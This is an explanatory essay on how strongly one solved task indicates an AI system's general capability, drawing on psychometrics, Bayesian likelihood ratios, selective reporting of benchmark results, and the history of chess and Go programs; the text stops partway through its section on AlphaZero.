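# How Much Solving One Task Reveals About an AI System's General Capability

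## What general capability means and why one task might indicate it

Researchers have long measured progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by the tasks machines can do, such as proving a theorem, beating a chess champion or passing a medical exam. A milestone is a task that people treat as a sign of such progress when a machine first solves it. This practice goes back to the start of the field. Marvin Minsky, one of its founders, described AI as getting machines to do "things that would require intelligence if done by people" (quoted in *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025).

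Suppose a machine passes a medical school's final exams for the first time. Should a hospital now expect it to take a patient's history or notice a dangerous prescription? Should a bank expect it to check contracts? The diagnostic value of this single result is how much it should change people's estimates of what else the machine can do.

### Three meanings of "general"

Arguments about milestones often go wrong because "general" has three meanings.

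One is breadth, the range of tasks that a system does well. Dhar and colleagues give it a formula. Let $f_M(t)$ be the score of model $M$ on task $t$, from 0 to 1, and let $Q$ give each task a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The model's generality is then its weighted average score:

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)]$$

Whether a system counts as general depends on the choice of $Q$. If a system writes excellent code and terrible contracts, the result depends on how much weight $Q$ gives to law, so a claim of breadth means little without a stated range of tasks. Dhar and colleagues also point out that two systems can have the same average even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They therefore also look at how success falls as tasks get harder, and count a system as more general if it succeeds up to some level of difficulty and then declines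 cleanly.

Psychologists usually use "general intelligence" to mean the tendency of scores on different tasks to rise and fall together. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, stresses that the term describes correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities. These correlations are a property of a group, and they can stay the same even when the range of tasks each system can do changes. For example, if every system in a group lost ten points on every task, every system would be less capable, but the correlations would not change.

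The last meaning of general capability is efficiency in learning new tasks, which the AI researcher François Chollet equates with intelligence. Suppose two systems translate Welsh equally well, but one trained on a million sentence pairs while the other read a grammar and a dictionary. The second would probably learn Breton more efficiently.

From here on, general capability means breadth, or how well a system performs across a wide, stated range of tasks, including tasks its makers did not build or train it for. Correlated scores are evidence about breadth because one good score is then a reason to expect others. Efficient learning is also evidence, because a system that learns efficiently should be able to fill gaps in its abilities with little extra training.

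### Language models and benchmarks

Most current evidence concerns language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. They can then answer requests in ordinary language. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, note that the same model can help an engineer write code and summarise a doctor's notes. Developers test these models on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. One widely used benchmark, MMLU, has questions from 57 fields, including mathematics, law and literature.

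Benchmarks cover only a small part of what people use AI models for. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a business owner who wants a model to answer clients' emails but has no benchmark for that task. She has to infer how well the model will answer emails from how well it does something else. Judging general capability from one solved task requires the same kind of inference, but about many more tasks.

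### How scores on different tasks hang together

The table below gives invented scores, in percent, for five systems on four tasks.

| System | Mathematics | Translation | Coding | Photo labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| B | 35 | 25 | 40 | 70 |
| C | 50 | 55 | 35 | 20 |
| D | 65 | 60 | 70 | 50 |
| E | 80 | 80 | 70 | 70 |

The five systems are the population, meaning the set of systems (or people) whose scores are compared. Mathematics and translation have a positive correlation, which means that systems that do better on one tend to do better on the other. The usual measure of correlation runs from −1 to 1, and for this pair it is 0.94. For translation and photo labelling it is only 0.08, but all six pairs have values above zero. When all the correlations in a table are positive, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold.

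A general factor, or *g*, is a single unobserved variable that statisticians fit to explain what the scores have in common. A simple stand-in is the first principal component, the weighted sum of the (standardised) scores that captures the most variance. In this table it captures 72 percent of the variance and ranks the systems from A at the bottom to E at the top. A task's loading is the correlation between its scores and the factor. Mathematics has a loading of 0.99, coding 0.96, translation 0.90 and photo labelling 0.44. So if a sixth system of the same sort scored high in mathematics, it would be reasonable to expect it to translate and code well. A high score in photo labelling would be much weaker evidence.

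The phrase "of the same sort" matters a great deal in that argument. Among systems A, B and C, the correlation between mathematics and photo labelling is −0.40, while among C, D and E it is 0.99. Three systems are far too few for a serious estimate, but even in large samples, correlations, and therefore loadings, depend on the population of systems measured.

Measuring correlations also requires scores that differ. If all five systems scored between 97 and 99 on another task, the differences would be mostly noise and wouldn't show whether scores on that task correlate with scores on the others. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Krakauer puts the threshold at about 90 percent. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a finding that nearly half of sixty benchmarks are saturated, and that saturation rises with a benchmark's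 age.

### The pattern in people

The psychologist Charles Spearman first described the positive manifold in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). At one preparatory school, he compared pupils' standing in Classics, French, English, mathematics, music and telling two musical tones apart. All fifteen correlations between these measures were positive, from 0.40 between music and telling tones apart to 0.83 between Classics and French. He concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate because they all draw, in different amounts, on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)".

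Spearman also estimated how closely each activity correlated with general intelligence, an early form of loading. He got 0.99 for Classics, 0.86 for mathematics, 0.70 for music and 0.44 for judging weights. He corrected these figures for measurement error, which raised them. Elsewhere in the paper, the same correction gives impossible correlations of 1.01 and 1.04, so the highest figures deserve some doubt. Later research strongly supports the positive correlations themselves. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, report that John Carroll reanalysed more than 400 twentieth-century studies and found positive correlations between the tests in every one.

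In people, the first component usually accounts for roughly 40 to 60 percent of the variance in test scores. *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations* (2019) pooled 97 samples with 52,340 people and found an average of 45.9 percent, similar to that in Western samples. The range is partly due to the choice of method. In *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, the first principal component accounted for 55 percent of the variance, while a fitted general factor accounted for 40 percent on the same tests. A principal component includes some of the variance specific to each test, which factor analysis separates out.

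People's scores on different cognitive tests tend to be correlated, but a very high score on one test predicts only a moderately high score on another. Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *If you are good at one intelligence task*, gave people random selections from 62 cognitive tests. Of the 1,891 correlations between pairs of tests, 98 percent were positive, and the average was 0.41. If someone scores two standard deviations above the mean on one test, which is in about the top 2 percent, a correlation of 0.41 makes the best guess for another test about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, or better than roughly 79 percent of people. Individuals vary widely around that estimate. For example, the best musician at Spearman's school was far from the top intellectually.

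Some tests are better guides to general capability than others. *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* describes research on a standard adult intelligence test in which subtests with higher loadings on *g* generally predicted school grades and class rank better.

A fitted factor summarizes correlations but doesn't identify their cause, because different mechanisms can produce the same correlations. For example, countries that win many medals in rowing also tend to win many in cycling, but population and money probably explain this without a single national talent for sport. Deary and colleagues similarly treat *g* as a finding that replicates reliably but whose meaning is not yet known. Psychologists still disagree over whether one ability, many overlapping ones or something else explains it.

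### Why people expect the same of machines

Strong chess players can also read a newspaper, follow directions and learn a new card game quickly. These abilities occur together so reliably in people that skill at chess can seem to indicate the others. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, and AlphaGo, which beat a leading Go player in 2016, had none of these other abilities, though their skill at these games might have led people to expect them.

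People make this inference in experiments. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 online workers answered trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated how well another person or an AI system had done. The researchers had chosen AI systems whose accuracy on each topic was close to that of the people. Even participants who saw the true scores after every set assumed that the AI's abilities in different topics were much more strongly correlated than a person's.

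In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested something closer to how people react to a milestone. They used school mathematics problems, of which ChatGPT 3.5 got 82 percent right and people got 67 percent right. The model's successes had no relation to how hard people found each problem. Participants still expected it to do worse on problems that are hard for people, and they raised their estimate of its ability more after it solved a hard problem than after it solved an easy one. Newer models have long since replaced ChatGPT 3.5, so the result doesn't show which problems are hard for current systems, but it is still good evidence about how people judge AI.

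The habit has limits. Vafa and colleagues asked people whether a model's answer to one question changed their expectations about another, and for most randomly chosen pairs of questions it did not. Familiarity with AI may also weaken the habit. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) found that, overall, mistakes on easy tasks did not discourage people from using an AI tool more than mistakes on hard ones did. The effect of difficulty was concentrated among participants who rarely read or watch anything about AI.

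It can be rational to carry an expectation from one task to another. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people used a simulated assistant for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. A participant whose belief in the assistant's accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task began the next with a belief three to four points higher. The researchers expected rational users to start afresh with each task, which seems too strong as a general rule. If systems that are good at grammar also tend to be good at planning trips, a rational user should carry over some belief, and the right amount depends on the correlation. In this experiment, there was no such correlation for users to track, because the researchers had fixed the accuracy on each task in advance.

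So correlations between people's performance on different tasks don't show that a machine that does well on one task will do well on others, and that inference needs separate evidence. Even among people, the correlations depend on who is in the group. Spearman noticed that correlations between academic subjects were somewhat smaller at Columbia University than in the schools he studied. He attributed this to specialisation, since each student chooses a few subjects and works mainly on those. An engineer can take specialisation much further than any student by building a machine that does only one thing.

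With language models, the distortion may be in the opposite direction. Krakauer points out that they are not independent draws from a natural population, because developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, train their models on overlapping text and optimise for known benchmarks. Later models therefore do better than early ones at everything, which raises the correlations whether or not any single ability lies behind them. The human figure of 40 to 60 percent could be far too high for specialised programs and too low for language models, and finding out requires scores from the machines themselves.

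## Weighing a success as evidence

Suppose an observer gives a new AI system a 10 percent chance of being general, meaning that it would score above an agreed threshold across a stated range of tasks. The system then solves a hard task that no machine has solved before. To work out how far to raise the estimate, the observer also needs to know how likely a general system would be to solve this task and how likely a narrow one would be.

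### The likelihood ratio

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 10 percent chance is odds of 1:9. Write $G$ for "the system is general", $N$ for "the system is narrow" and $E$ for the result. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is then

$$\frac{P(G \mid E)}{P(N \mid E)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(N)} \times \frac{P(E \mid G)}{P(E \mid N)}$$

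The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, and the observer multiplies the old odds by it to get the new ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) describes it as the degree to which a hypothesis predicts the data better than its negation does. If general and narrow systems were equally likely to solve the task, the ratio would be 1 and a success would leave the odds unchanged.

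Suppose a system has a 10 percent chance of being general, and a general system would solve the task with probability 0.8. If narrow systems solve it with probability 0.4, the likelihood ratio is 2, and a success raises the odds that the system is general from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of about 18 percent. If narrow systems solve it with probability 0.02, the ratio is 40, and a success raises the odds to 40:9, a probability of about 82 percent.

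The ratio for a failure is the probability that a general system fails the task divided by the probability that a narrow system does. A general system fails either task with probability 0.2. If narrow systems fail with probability 0.6, the ratio is one third, and a failure lowers the estimate from 10 percent to 3.6 percent. If they fail with probability 0.98, the ratio is about 0.2, and the estimate falls to 2.2 percent. A failure is therefore similar evidence on both tasks, even though a success is much stronger evidence on the second.

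| Chance that a general system succeeds | Chance that a narrow system succeeds | Estimate after success | Estimate after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 18% | 3.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 82% | 2.2% |
| 0.02 | 0.0005 | 82% | 9.8% |

The bottom row describes a task so hard that even general systems nearly always fail it. A success provides as much evidence of general capability as in the row above, because the ratio is again 40, but a failure provides almost no evidence against it.

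Doctors read medical tests the same way. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* gives the example of a test with a likelihood ratio of 10.3 for a positive result and 0.3 for a negative one. If a patient had a 10 percent chance of having the disease before the test, a positive result raises that chance to 53 percent and a negative one lowers it to 3 percent.

A success is better evidence of general capability when narrow systems can rarely do the task, however hard people find it. Almost nobody can multiply two fifty-digit numbers in their head, but a very simple program does it every time. If a general system would succeed with probability 0.8, the likelihood ratio is 0.8, and a success lowers the chance that the system is general from 10 percent to about 8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives the general principle that evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining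 its competitors. For a milestone, the main competitor is the hypothesis that the system can do this one task and little else.

### From one score to an estimate

Most benchmarks produce scores, which are more detailed than a pass or a fail, and general capability also comes in degrees. The same reasoning applies to scores and degrees of capability using loadings, which researchers estimate from the scores of many systems.

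Suppose that a task score $z$ and the general factor $g$ are both standardised, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the population, and that both follow a bell curve. If the task has loading $L$, then

$$z = Lg + \sqrt{1 - L^2}\,e$$

where $e$ is the part of the score that the general factor does not explain. For an observer who sees only the score, the expected value of $g$ is $Lz$ and the remaining variance is $1 - L^2$.

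If a system scores two standard deviations above the mean on a task with a loading of 0.9, the best estimate of its general factor is 1.8, with a remaining variance of 0.19. In 90 percent of such cases the true value lies between about 1.1 and 2.5, so the system is almost certainly well above average. If the loading is 0.5, the same score gives a best estimate of only 1.0, with a remaining variance of 0.75. The 90 percent range then runs from about −0.4 to 2.4, so the system could be slightly below average.

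More tasks narrow the range. Statisticians call one divided by the variance the precision, and precisions from independent sources add up. Before seeing any scores, the observer has a variance of 1 and therefore a precision of 1. Each task then adds $L^2/(1 - L^2)$, so after $k$ tasks the remaining variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(g \mid z_1, \ldots, z_k) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{L_i^2}{1 - L_i^2}}$$

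One task with a loading of 0.7 adds 0.96 to the precision (the inverse of the variance) of the general factor estimate, leaving a variance of 0.51. A second such task reduces the variance to about 0.34. If a system scores 2 on the first task, its expected general factor is 1.4. The estimate rises to about 1.9 if the system also scores 2 on the second task, and falls to about 0.9 if it scores 0.

It takes thirteen tasks with a loading of 0.5 to match one with a loading of 0.9, because each of the weaker tasks adds 0.33 to the precision and the stronger one adds 4.26.

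All this assumes that the tasks have nothing in common except the general factor, which psychometricians (specialists in measuring mental abilities) call local independence. As Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* explains, this assumption can fail when several questions concern the same reading passage or use the same prompt template. Two coding benchmarks would also violate it, since both depend on coding skill. If two tasks have loadings of 0.7 and the unexplained parts of their scores have a correlation of 0.5, they leave a variance of 0.44 instead of 0.34. If the unexplained parts correlate perfectly, the second task adds nothing. Ten coding benchmarks may therefore provide little more evidence about general capability than two or three would.

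### Difficulty and discrimination

Psychometricians developed item response theory to handle single questions that a person either passes or fails. Many AI researchers now use it for benchmarks. In the version that Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply to language models, the chance that a system of ability $\theta$ passes a question is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

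The probability of success forms an S-shaped curve when plotted against ability. The difficulty $b$ is the ability at which a system has a 50 percent chance of success, so a harder question shifts the curve to the right. The discrimination $a$ sets how steep the curve is in the middle. If the curve is steep, systems just below the difficulty usually fail and those just above it usually pass, while if it is shallow, strong systems often fail and weak ones often pass.

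How much one answer narrows the estimate of ability depends on a quantity called the information:

$$I = a^2 P(1 - P)$$

Information grows with the square of discrimination, so doubling discrimination quadruples the information. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes this as a strong effect. Discrimination is closely linked to the loadings above, because a question with a high loading has a steep curve. In the variant of the theory that uses a bell curve, $a^2$ exactly equals $L^2/(1 - L^2)$, the precision that a task score adds.

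The term $P(1 - P)$ is largest, at 0.25, when the system has an even chance of passing. It falls to 0.0099 when the chance is 99 percent or 1 percent, so a task that systems of similar ability pass at either of those rates gives about 25 times less information than one they pass half the time. A test made up of both extremes can look balanced and still give very little information, as happened with AI systems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

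Two benchmarks can be equally difficult but differ in discrimination. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope, which measures discrimination, is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI.

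| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score of a system at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score of a system at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass (150 against 140) | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Likelihood ratio of a fail (150 against 140) | 0.67 | 0.37 |

Each likelihood ratio in the table is the expected score of a system at 150 divided by that of a system at 140. This is the same division as before, with these systems in place of the general and narrow ones, and the expected score serves as the chance of passing one randomly chosen question. One ARC-AGI pass is stronger evidence for telling these two systems apart than two WeirdML passes, although the benchmarks are equally hard.

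Hard subjects can be the least informative. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) fitted curves to questions from MMLU. High school psychology and high school government and politics had some of the highest average discrimination. College mathematics, abstract algebra and high school mathematics had the lowest, although they were relatively hard for the models. The finding depends on which models the researchers analysed, and perhaps on MMLU's multiple-choice format, because a weak model that guesses will sometimes pass a question that a stronger one gets wrong. Bad questions also contribute, as Hofmann and colleagues found that many low-discrimination questions had the wrong answer marked as correct.

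Epoch AI regards performance on harder benchmarks as more informative about general capability. This is usually right for the strongest systems, because they score close to 100 percent on everything easy, but it is wrong for weak ones. When Hofmann and colleagues simulated a model improving during training, the most informative questions shifted from very easy ones at the start to very hard ones at the end.

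They also tested a method that picks informative questions by matching each new question to the model's estimated ability. They checked how well the result predicted the model's rank on a different benchmark for the same skill. With ten questions per benchmark, the predicted rank was off by an average of 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for an existing method that used the same number of questions.

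A task's discrimination is also harder to judge by inspection than its difficulty. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) asked language models to assess school exercises and found them reasonably good at comparing difficulty but notably worse at predicting which exercises would separate strong pupils from weak ones. People who call a task a milestone usually go by how hard it looks, but someone has to test it on both general and narrow systems to find out whether it separates them.

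### Announced successes and hidden failures

So far the observer has known that the system tried only one task and passed it. Readers of AI news seldom know this, because developers can try many tasks and announce only the successes. Suppose a narrow system has a 5 percent chance of passing each of 20 independent tasks. The chance that it fails all of them is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 percent, so its developers have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one success to announce.

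A success is weaker evidence of general capability if the makers tried many tasks and announced only a task the system passed. Suppose a general system would pass each task with probability 0.8, and any other system with probability 0.05. An observer who thinks the makers tried only the announced task will use a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.05, or 16, and raise a 10 percent estimate that the system is general to nearly two thirds. But if the makers tried 20 tasks, a general system would almost certainly pass at least one, and any other system would do so with probability 0.64. The ratio is then only 1/0.64, or about 1.6, and the estimate should rise to about 15 percent. A full record of one pass and nineteen failures would almost rule out a general system of this kind.

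Several announced successes are much stronger evidence of general capability than one, because the same narrow system would pass five or more of the 20 tasks only about once in 400 times.

The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complains that in mathematics "successes are announced and failures are not", and that developers often do not disclose how many attempts they made or how much they spent. In August 2026 OpenAI released proofs for ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. It said each proof cost under $2,000, but the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that it did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

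OpenAI's reporting improved two months later, when it announced another large set of results in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and said it was also publishing statistics on how many problems it had attempted. The model had received about 4,000 problems, and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the results fell into 372 groups, a rate of about 9 percent. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note that 63 percent of the 372 were full solutions, or about 6 percent of the problems attempted. They contrast the overall rate with the 45 percent in an earlier OpenAI announcement. A different choice of problems could produce a gap like that with no change in the model, so a success rate means little without the list of problems attempted.

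None of this makes a solved problem any less solved. The failures matter for predicting what the system will do with the next problem.

Repeated attempts at one task raise the chance of at least one success, just as single attempts at many tasks do. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested five AI models on 68 open conjectures chosen in advance from a collection of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or liked. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures and the other four models solved none. Further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with larger budgets, raised the total to five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original test.

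The five solutions also varied widely in reliability. GPT-6 Astra settled a question about colouring infinite graphs in all six attempts, but proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture, which concerns trees inside graphs, in only one of three. An announcement that listed both as solved would hide this difference. All 172 attempts that Adamczewski and Bloom completed on 56 of the remaining conjectures failed.

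Developers can also test many versions of a model and publish the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, allowed a few companies to do this in private. In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Meta tested 27 versions of its Llama 4 model before one release. Because versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that these 27 count as between 5 and 19 independent tries, depending on how similar they are. If each try has a 5 percent chance of succeeding by luck, 5 tries give a 23 percent chance of at least one success, and 19 give 62 percent.

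The choice of task can mislead even when the system made only one attempt. The S-shaped curves above assume that a system with higher ability has a better chance on every question. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) drops this assumption, because models also have systematic strengths on particular questions. It places models and questions on a map, where a model does better on nearby questions than its overall ability would predict. A developer who knows where its model is strong can choose a task from that part of the map.

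The relevant number is then the chance that a narrow system passes a task its makers picked for it. A typical narrow system might pass a given task 2 percent of the time, but it might pass 40 percent of the time if its makers can choose a task that suits it. If a general system passes 80 percent of the time in both cases, the likelihood ratio falls from 40 to 2.

The best protection against selective reporting is for someone other than the developer to choose the tasks beforehand and publish every result. Epoch AI, for example, balances developers' own figures with results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards, because both report low scores as well as high ones.

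### If the numbers are guesses

A sceptic could object that "general" and "narrow" are not two boxes, and that nobody knows the probabilities anyway.

The first half of this objection is right and important. Suppose the observer adds a third possibility, a system that is good at all of mathematics but little else. Let the starting estimates be 70 percent narrow, 20 percent mathematical and 10 percent general, and let their chances of solving some new mathematical problem be 2, 60 and 80 percent. After a success, the estimates are about 7 percent narrow, 56 percent mathematical and 37 percent general. With only two categories, the estimate for the general system was 82 percent. The success still makes a narrow system unlikely, but a mathematical system is now more likely than a general one. An observer who uses two categories must therefore average over everything that isn't general when estimating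 how often a "narrow" system would succeed.

Bayes' rule works for any number of hypotheses, so they can be as specific as the question requires. Tao states the claim that AI can do research mathematics as a template: some tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, can do some tasks in some fields with some success rate. Each way of filling in the "somes" gives a different hypothesis, and a single result can be strong evidence for the weaker ones while barely supporting the more ambitious ones.

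The continuous version uses no categories. Epoch AI reports a model's capability as an average with a 90 percent interval around it, which leaves readers to draw their own line for "general", or none. However, Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index despite being very capable in its own field. According to *General capability*, the size of a step on such a scale also depends on modelling assumptions, so a ten-point gain does not represent a fixed amount of extra capability. But the order of systems and the width of the intervals are still useful for judging how much a result has settled.

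Observers who can't estimate these probabilities precisely can use ranges. Suppose a general system would succeed with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9. If narrow systems pass a task 2 to 10 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio is between 5 and 45, and a success raises a 10 percent estimate that the system is general to between 36 and 83 percent. If narrow systems pass the task 30 to 60 percent of the time, the ratio is between 0.8 and 3, and the new estimate is between 8 and 25 percent. Both ranges are wide, but they don't overlap, so even rough numbers are enough to show which success is stronger evidence.

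*Position* (2025) argues for treating every AI evaluation as an inference of this sort and stating its assumptions about capability explicitly. People make these assumptions even when they don't state them. Someone who says that a solved problem "proves" general intelligence assumes that narrow systems almost never solve such problems, while someone who dismisses the success assumes that they often do. If both write down how often they think narrow systems solve such problems, they can see where they disagree.

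As the Stanford AIMS Lab points out, a person usually meets a test question once, but researchers can give an AI system the same question many times and measure how often it passes. The chance that a narrow system would succeed is harder to measure, because researchers need narrow systems that people have seriously tried to build for the task. When a machine does something for the first time, there may not be any.

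## Chess and Go: how the way a task is solved changes what it shows

When researchers first took up chess, no machine played it well, so they had to guess how well a machine built only for chess could play. Many wrongly thought that a machine able to beat strong players would need abilities useful far beyond chess.

### What people expected of chess

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Claude Shannon (1950), the founder of information theory, set out how a computer might play. He conceded that the question was perhaps of no practical importance, but he hoped a solution would act as a "wedge" for attacking other problems. He listed eight kinds of machine that might follow, including machines to translate languages, route telephone calls, orchestrate a melody and make logical deductions. He thought chess was a good place to start because it has exact rules and a clear goal, and because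 people generally believe that playing it well requires thinking. A chess machine would therefore force them either to accept that machines might think or to narrow what they meant by "thinking".

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote an early chess program, claimed in *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958) that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years (Lowry, 2021, *When Moore's Law Killed Chess*), but it took forty.

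In his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that programs able to beat anyone at chess would be "programs of general intelligence" and might get bored with chess and want to talk about poetry (quoted in Davis, *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*).

Shannon expected the techniques behind a chess machine to help people build other machines, whereas Hofstadter expected the chess machine itself to have other abilities. Hofstadter thought a narrow program had almost no chance of beating everyone at chess, which made the likelihood ratio so high that a victory would have been nearly conclusive evidence of a general system.

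### How Deep Blue played

In principle a computer could play perfect chess by following every possible game to its end. Shannon estimated that there are about $10^{120}$ of them, and that a machine checking one per microsecond would need more than $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move. A practical program therefore looks a limited number of moves ahead and estimates how good each resulting position is.

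The formula for that estimate is called an evaluation function. Shannon's example gave a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. It also subtracted points for weak pawns and added a little for freedom of movement. The program then assumes that each side will choose its best move. In one of Shannon's diagrams, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move that leads to +1.

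A program can skip much of this work. Once it has calculated that the first move guarantees +1 and found one reply to the second move that leads to −7, it can drop the second move without checking Black's other replies. This shortcut, known as alpha-beta search, gives the same answer as checking everything.

IBM's Deep Blue used the same two ingredients on an enormous scale when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½ in 1997. Its evaluation function combined more than 8,000 factors, according to the computer scientist Michael Nielsen in *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?*. One factor slightly lowered a rook's value when a pawn of its own colour stood in front of it. Deep Blue lowered the value less if that pawn could move out of the way by capturing something, a rule its developers considered crucial to the second game against Kasparov.

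The search ran on 480 special chips. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, explains that each chip handled at least two million positions a second, and that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do the same work for one position. The whole machine averaged about 200 million positions a second. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) also credit a database of grandmaster games and "search extensions", which made the program look further ahead along the lines that seemed most important.

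### Why little of it carried over

Nielsen writes that Deep Blue's technology turned out to be useful for "chess and not much else". Its 8,000 factors were facts about chess, and its chips could play only chess, as an article in The Conversation points out. Its search was more general but old, and Nielsen thinks it differed little from that of many programs written in the 1960s.

Chess programmers had even adapted the search to chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the methods of Stockfish, a later champion program with a similar design. One method discards lines of play on the assumption that passing would be worse than making a move. That assumption is nearly always true in chess, but it would be useless in a program for scheduling trains or diagnosing patients.

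The historian Hansen Hsu notes in *AI and Play, Part 2* (2020) that research on games helped develop search algorithms that people still use. But most of that work came before Deep Blue's victory in 1997, so it gave little reason to expect more from the victory.

Deep Blue is evidence against Hofstadter's inference. Davis observed that it could not answer the question "What is checkmate?" or work out whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. He was writing about the 1996 version, which lost its match to Kasparov, but the version that won a year later had the same basic design. That win showed that a narrow program could beat the world champion. Anyone who had thought that almost impossible should then have treated winning at chess as almost no evidence of general capability.

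Shannon might have been less surprised. He distinguished programs that examine every line to a fixed depth (Type A) from programs that examine only promising lines (Type B). Lowry reports that Shannon preferred Type B because it was closer to how people play, but engineers mostly built Type A programs because they were easier to make. The early predictions may have been reasonable for a machine that played chess the way people do, but a machine didn't have to play that way to play well.

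### Why the same recipe failed in Go

Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory. The first player has 361 possible moves, while a typical chess position has about 38, according to Hansen Hsu. Looking four moves ahead at those rates gives about 2 million lines of play in chess and nearly 17 billion in Go. The Conversation reports that Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, argued in 2007 that using Deep Blue's strategy in Go would require a machine a million times faster.

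Even a fast search is useful only if the program can tell good positions from bad ones when it stops looking, and nobody knew how to write rules for that in Go. The stones are all alike, so there is no equivalent of counting a chess queen as nine pawns. Strong players talk about a position having "good shape", but decades of attempts to turn such judgements into formulas failed.

Go programs improved after 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates a position by playing many partly random games from it and counting each side's wins. They still played far below the best humans.

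### How AlphaGo played

AlphaGo, which the AI company DeepMind built, replaced the hand-written evaluation with one that it learned. Nielsen describes the process roughly as follows.

1. DeepMind took 150,000 games by good human players and trained a neural network to predict their moves. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, and training changes them in tiny steps to improve the result.
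2. The network then played against earlier versions of itself, with further small changes that made it more likely to win. At this stage it could choose moves without looking ahead, about as well as a human amateur.
3. To estimate how good a position was, AlphaGo used games in which the network played itself from that position. A second network learned to predict the winner.
4. During a real game, AlphaGo searched through possible continuations, concentrating on moves that the first network considered likely and using the estimated chance of winning to compare the results.

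In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to commentators but helped it win. Hansen Hsu says the move has changed how people play.

People no longer had to explain what makes a Go position good. But they still had to supply the rules, the search procedure, a large collection of expert games, and some hand-coded information about the board, such as how many empty points were next to a group of stones.

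### AlphaZero

DeepMind next stopped training on human games. AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely by playing itself, and AlphaZero extended the approach to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

AlphaZero has one network. It takes a position $s$ and produces two things, a probability for each possible move, $\mathbf{p}$, and an expected result, $v$, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

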